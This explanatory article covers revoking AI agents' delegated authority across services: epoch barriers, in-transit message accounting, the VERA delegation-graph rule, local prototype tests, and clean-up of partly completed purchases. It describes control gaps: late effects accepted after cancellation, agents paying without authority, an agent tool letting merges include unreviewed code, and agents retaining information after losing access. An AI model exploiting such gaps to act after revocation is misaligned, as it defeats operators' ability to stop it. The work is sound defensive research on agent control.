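The trials show that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use, because Santos-Grueiro paused the requests on purpose and chose the cases for their variety. They also show why a correct status report can mislead. He calls the last moment at which anything can prevent an effect the "effect frontier". In Kafka, that moment is when the server adds the record to its log, which happens after the permission check. A revocation that changes only the check doesn't stop requests that have already passed it but haven't yet been added to the log.

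His repair for Kafka blocked new uses of the old permission and delayed reporting success until earlier requests had finished. For Kubernetes he added a second permission check close to the effect, and for NATS he made the system wait for work it had already handed out. With these changes, no old request took effect after the system reported success, and all legitimate requests in the trials still completed.

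### Retiring one grant across several services

One operator can repair a single Kafka system, but the sensor purchase involves a company, a supplier, a shipping agent and a carrier, and a message can be travelling between any two of them when the manager revokes the grant. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this case. They call the original grant the root because all the delegated authority descends from it. The protocol aims for root-scoped quiescence, a state in which no service it covers can accept another effect under that grant. The agents can continue other work.

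The protocol takes five steps:

1. The company's authority ledger retires the grant's current epoch, say 7, and moves to 8. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 7. The same transaction fixes a list of every service that could act under the grant and a list of every message already sent between them under it.
2. Each service that can still cause an effect places a barrier in its own log. It refuses every request under epoch 7 that comes after the barrier.
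3. Each service reports what has become of the work it held under epoch 7. It also issues a receipt for every effect that it had accepted before the barrier and that the retirement still concerns.
4. A coordinator checks that each message in transit has reached a known end.
5. A separate verifier combines the reports and returns a verdict.

Step 1 alone doesn't stop a payment that the company approved on Tuesday. The payment provider may receive it after the ledger has retired epoch 7 but before the provider has placed its barrier. It may accept the payment, provided that it also issues a receipt. If *k* is an effect under the old epoch at service *p*, and *b*<sub>p</sub> is that service's barrier, the rule is

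*k* ≺<sub>p</sub> *b*<sub>p</sub>,

where ≺<sub>p</sub> means "comes earlier in *p*'s own log". The protocol never tries to order events by comparing numbers from two different logs, since entry 500 at the supplier may be older or newer than entry 90 at the carrier. The ACCA proposal's epoch check does something similar at a single enforcement point, but here every service needs a barrier of its own.

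Messages in transit need separate treatment because local reports can all be true and still give the wrong answer. The purchasing agent's server may report that it has nothing left to send, and the shipping agent's server may report that it has received nothing, while the instruction to pay the carrier is on its way from one to the other. Every message therefore has a unique identifier. Let T be the identifiers on the list fixed in step 1, S those that the senders report, and D those for which somebody reports an ending. The coordinator requires

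S = T = D,

with exactly one ending for each message. A named recipient may have accepted it, a barrier may have refused it, or it may have expired under a deadline that the system enforces. If a recipient accepted the message, its service also has to account for the resulting work. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The verifier returns "quiescent" if every service on the list has placed its barrier and accounted for its work, and every message has an ending. It returns "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that something is still live, such as an open reservation at supplier two. If nothing is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". Known live work takes priority, so the open reservation makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if a carrier is unreachable. New evidence can change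 either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent", but the passage of time alone can't.

Separate verdicts help the manager decide what to do. She knows which company to call about an open reservation, but with an indeterminate verdict she may first have to find out whether anything is wrong.

Some services will never provide enough evidence for a positive verdict. Suppose the carrier's system can't list its pending work or refuse old requests. It might have no work left, or it might hold a delayed instruction to charge the company, and the verifier would observe the same thing either way. A verdict of "quiescent" would be wrong if the instruction exists, but a verifier that never returns "quiescent" withholds a correct verdict when nothing is left. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid both failures without further evidence, so they require it to return "indeterminate" in such cases.

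### A worker with two grants

Retiring a grant has to stop the work that depends on it without stopping anything else. Suppose the company's warehouse manager has also hired the shipping agent to move stock between two sites. The agent then has authority under the purchasing manager's grant, A, and the warehouse manager's grant, B. If the system ends A by cutting off every agent that ever received authority under it, the stock transfer stops even though B is still in force. This also disrupts any haulier that the shipping agent has hired for the transfer.

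VERA has an exact rule for deciding which agents lose authority. Draw an arrow from each person or agent that delegates to the agent that receives the authority. Call this graph G, and let reach(G) be everyone whom a path connects to an original grant. If somebody withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that lose their authority are those in

reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {*e*}),

which means those that had a path before and have none afterwards. The shipping agent still has a path from the warehouse manager, so it stays authorized.

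The rule also prevents the opposite error of revoking too little. Suppose the shipping agent works only for the purchasing manager and has hired a haulier through another company's system. A company that looks only in its own records would cut off the shipping agent and miss the haulier. VERA's graph includes signed delegations from all the companies involved, so the haulier loses its authority too.

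Liu and colleagues tested VERA 20 times on each of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In all 320 cases where an agent lost one delegation but had another, VERA kept the agent authorized, while cutting off all descendants stopped it. Both results follow from the rules themselves, so they mainly confirm that the software applies the rules correctly. At least one agent had several delegators in 13 of the 25 combinations, which suggests that shared agents arise easily, although the researchers chose the workflows.

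When several delegations are withdrawn at once, VERA has to remove all the withdrawn arrows before it looks for paths. If both managers withdraw their delegations, each withdrawal considered alone leaves the shipping agent with the other path, so software that checks them separately and then combines the results revokes nobody. On random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals.

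In VERA, one surviving path is enough. A company that requires two managers to approve a large payment needs a different rule, because losing either approval should stop the payment. Zhu and Wang therefore record which sets of grants are sufficient for each piece of work. Two separate sets, {A} and {B}, mean either grant is enough, while the single set {A, B} means the work needs both.

They also record which set the work is using. This matters because VERA determines who keeps authority, but doesn't deal with work already sent out under the old delegation. The shipping agent may rightly keep its authority under B and still have a queued instruction to pay for the sensor delivery. If the system checked only whether the agent had some valid grant, that payment would go through.

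Suppose the shipping agent has booked one lorry for both the sensors and the stock. It made the booking under grant A, but grant B would also have justified it. When the manager retires A, the system can move the booking to B in a single step after a new authorization decision, provided the operation stays the same and its permitted effects don't grow. The system then records a receipt for the move, because without one someone could keep A's work running by relabelling it as B's. B doesn't support the payment for the sensor delivery, so that payment can't move and has to stop.

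### Seventeen tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with software running on one machine. In the main comparison, a worker process schedules an effect, receives and acknowledges a cancellation, then attempts the effect anyway. They varied what happened between the scheduling and the attempt.

| What happened after the worker scheduled the effect | Runs | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
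| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancellation and retirement of the epoch, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retirement and a barrier | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

The worker behaved the same way in the first three rows, so the comparison shows that the barrier stopped the effect. Retiring the epoch prevented new delegations but let the scheduled effect through, as expected from the design.

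The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and work with two grants. Two cases with insufficient evidence produced "indeterminate". In another, a worker that needed both A and B presented only B, and the system refused it. The software matched the expected outcome in all 17 cases.

A second program, which shares no code with the first, checked the recorded events and reached the same result on all 17. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated the hashes to match. For example, one altered record showed a message being sent after the epoch had ended. The second program rejected all 44, so it must have checked what the events implied as well as whether the hashes matched.

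The checker's success supports the claim that the prototype follows its own rules. But the tests made no network requests and used no real credentials, payments or outside companies, and the "effects" were entries in a local file. The test cases name types of service, such as MCP and A2A, but didn't connect to real ones. The same two people designed the protocol, the cases and the checker, so their misunderstandings could be built into the checker even though its code is separate.

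The proofs don't fill this gap, because they assume three things that a real deployment would have to establish: that someone has listed every service that can act under the grant, that each service has placed a barrier no request can bypass, and that its reports are true. A signature proves that supplier two sent a report, but the report could still omit an order. The tests also don't show how long a revocation would take across several companies or how often the verdict would be "indeterminate". If most suppliers can't provide the evidence, the manager will rarely get a positive answer.

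Santos-Grueiro's tests on real software gave mixed results on whether suppliers could support such barriers. His repairs worked in the systems he tested, which suggests that barriers are practical for an operator who controls the software. An outside company often has to work with whatever controls a tool offers. GitHub's own interface can restrict a merge to the version of the code that somebody reviewed, but the MCP tool he tested had no such option. In all 25 trials that reproduced the tool's behaviour, the merge included code changed after the review. He also followed one safety control through each of 20 operations, and only 11 of the agent tools preserved it. A company that reaches a supplier through such tools may not be able to place the barrier it needs, even if the supplier's underlying system supports one.

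### What happens to a half-finished purchase

A complete revocation prevents new effects but does not undo earlier ones. When the manager retires the grant on Wednesday, the parts of the purchase may be at different stages.

| Stage on Wednesday | Effect of the revocation | What remains to be done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has drafted an order but not sent it | No service accepts the order under the old grant | Nothing |
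| An order is waiting in the company's own queue | The barrier refuses it | Tell anyone who was expecting it |
| Supplier two is holding sensors on a reservation | The agent can't turn the reservation into an order | Ask the supplier to release the sensors |
| The agent has sent a payment and received no reply | The payment may or may not have gone through | Ask the provider, and keep the money reserved until it answers |
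| The provider accepted a payment before its barrier | The payment stands, and the provider issues a receipt | Seek a refund, or accept the goods |
| The carrier has accepted the booking | The lorry may still arrive | Cancel the booking, possibly for a fee |

The unanswered payment is the most awkward case. The company has to treat it like any other payment whose reply was lost, because the revocation may have come too late to stop it. According to Zhu and Wang, AID-Guard likewise never assumes that a later revocation cancelled a request it had already sent.

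Revocation can't undo an accepted payment because the money has already moved and the supplier may have a contract. A refund or cancellation is a new action that somebody must have the authority to request, and the other party may refuse it. The purchasing agent can no longer cancel the lorry because the manager has just revoked its authority to deal with the carrier. Zhu and Wang treat this clean-up as a separate task with its own authorization. Moving from epoch 7 to epoch 8 doesn't create that authorization, so the manager has to issue a new grant. She could limit it to releasing the reservation, cancelling the booking and requesting refunds, and give it to a different agent if she no longer trusts the first.

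Stopping halfway can cost more than finishing. If the company has already paid $4,400 for the sensors, cancelling a $600 delivery leaves it with goods it owns and can't use. The manager could avoid this by issuing separate grants for buying and delivery at the start. She could then retire the buying grant and let the delivery grant run, but she would have to make sure the delivery grant didn't allow new purchases.

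A refund also doesn't repair a failed revocation. If a provider accepts a payment after its barrier and later returns the money, the company's accounts balance, but an agent without authority has still made a payment. Santos-Grueiro counts this as a violation whatever happens afterwards, since the control was supposed to prevent the effect. This is the right rule because the next late effect may be irreversible.

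The barriers cover only the effects that pass through them, so they can't recall information an agent has already received. After revocation, the shipping agent still has the delivery address and the price the company paid for the sensors. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can outlast the permission to read its source, so an agent may keep using last week's stock figures after losing access to the stock records.

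A verdict of "quiescent" means that no further commitments can arise under the old grant, provided the list of services was complete and their reports were true. The receipts issued at the barriers show which outstanding payments and bookings went through, so the manager can settle those one by one.
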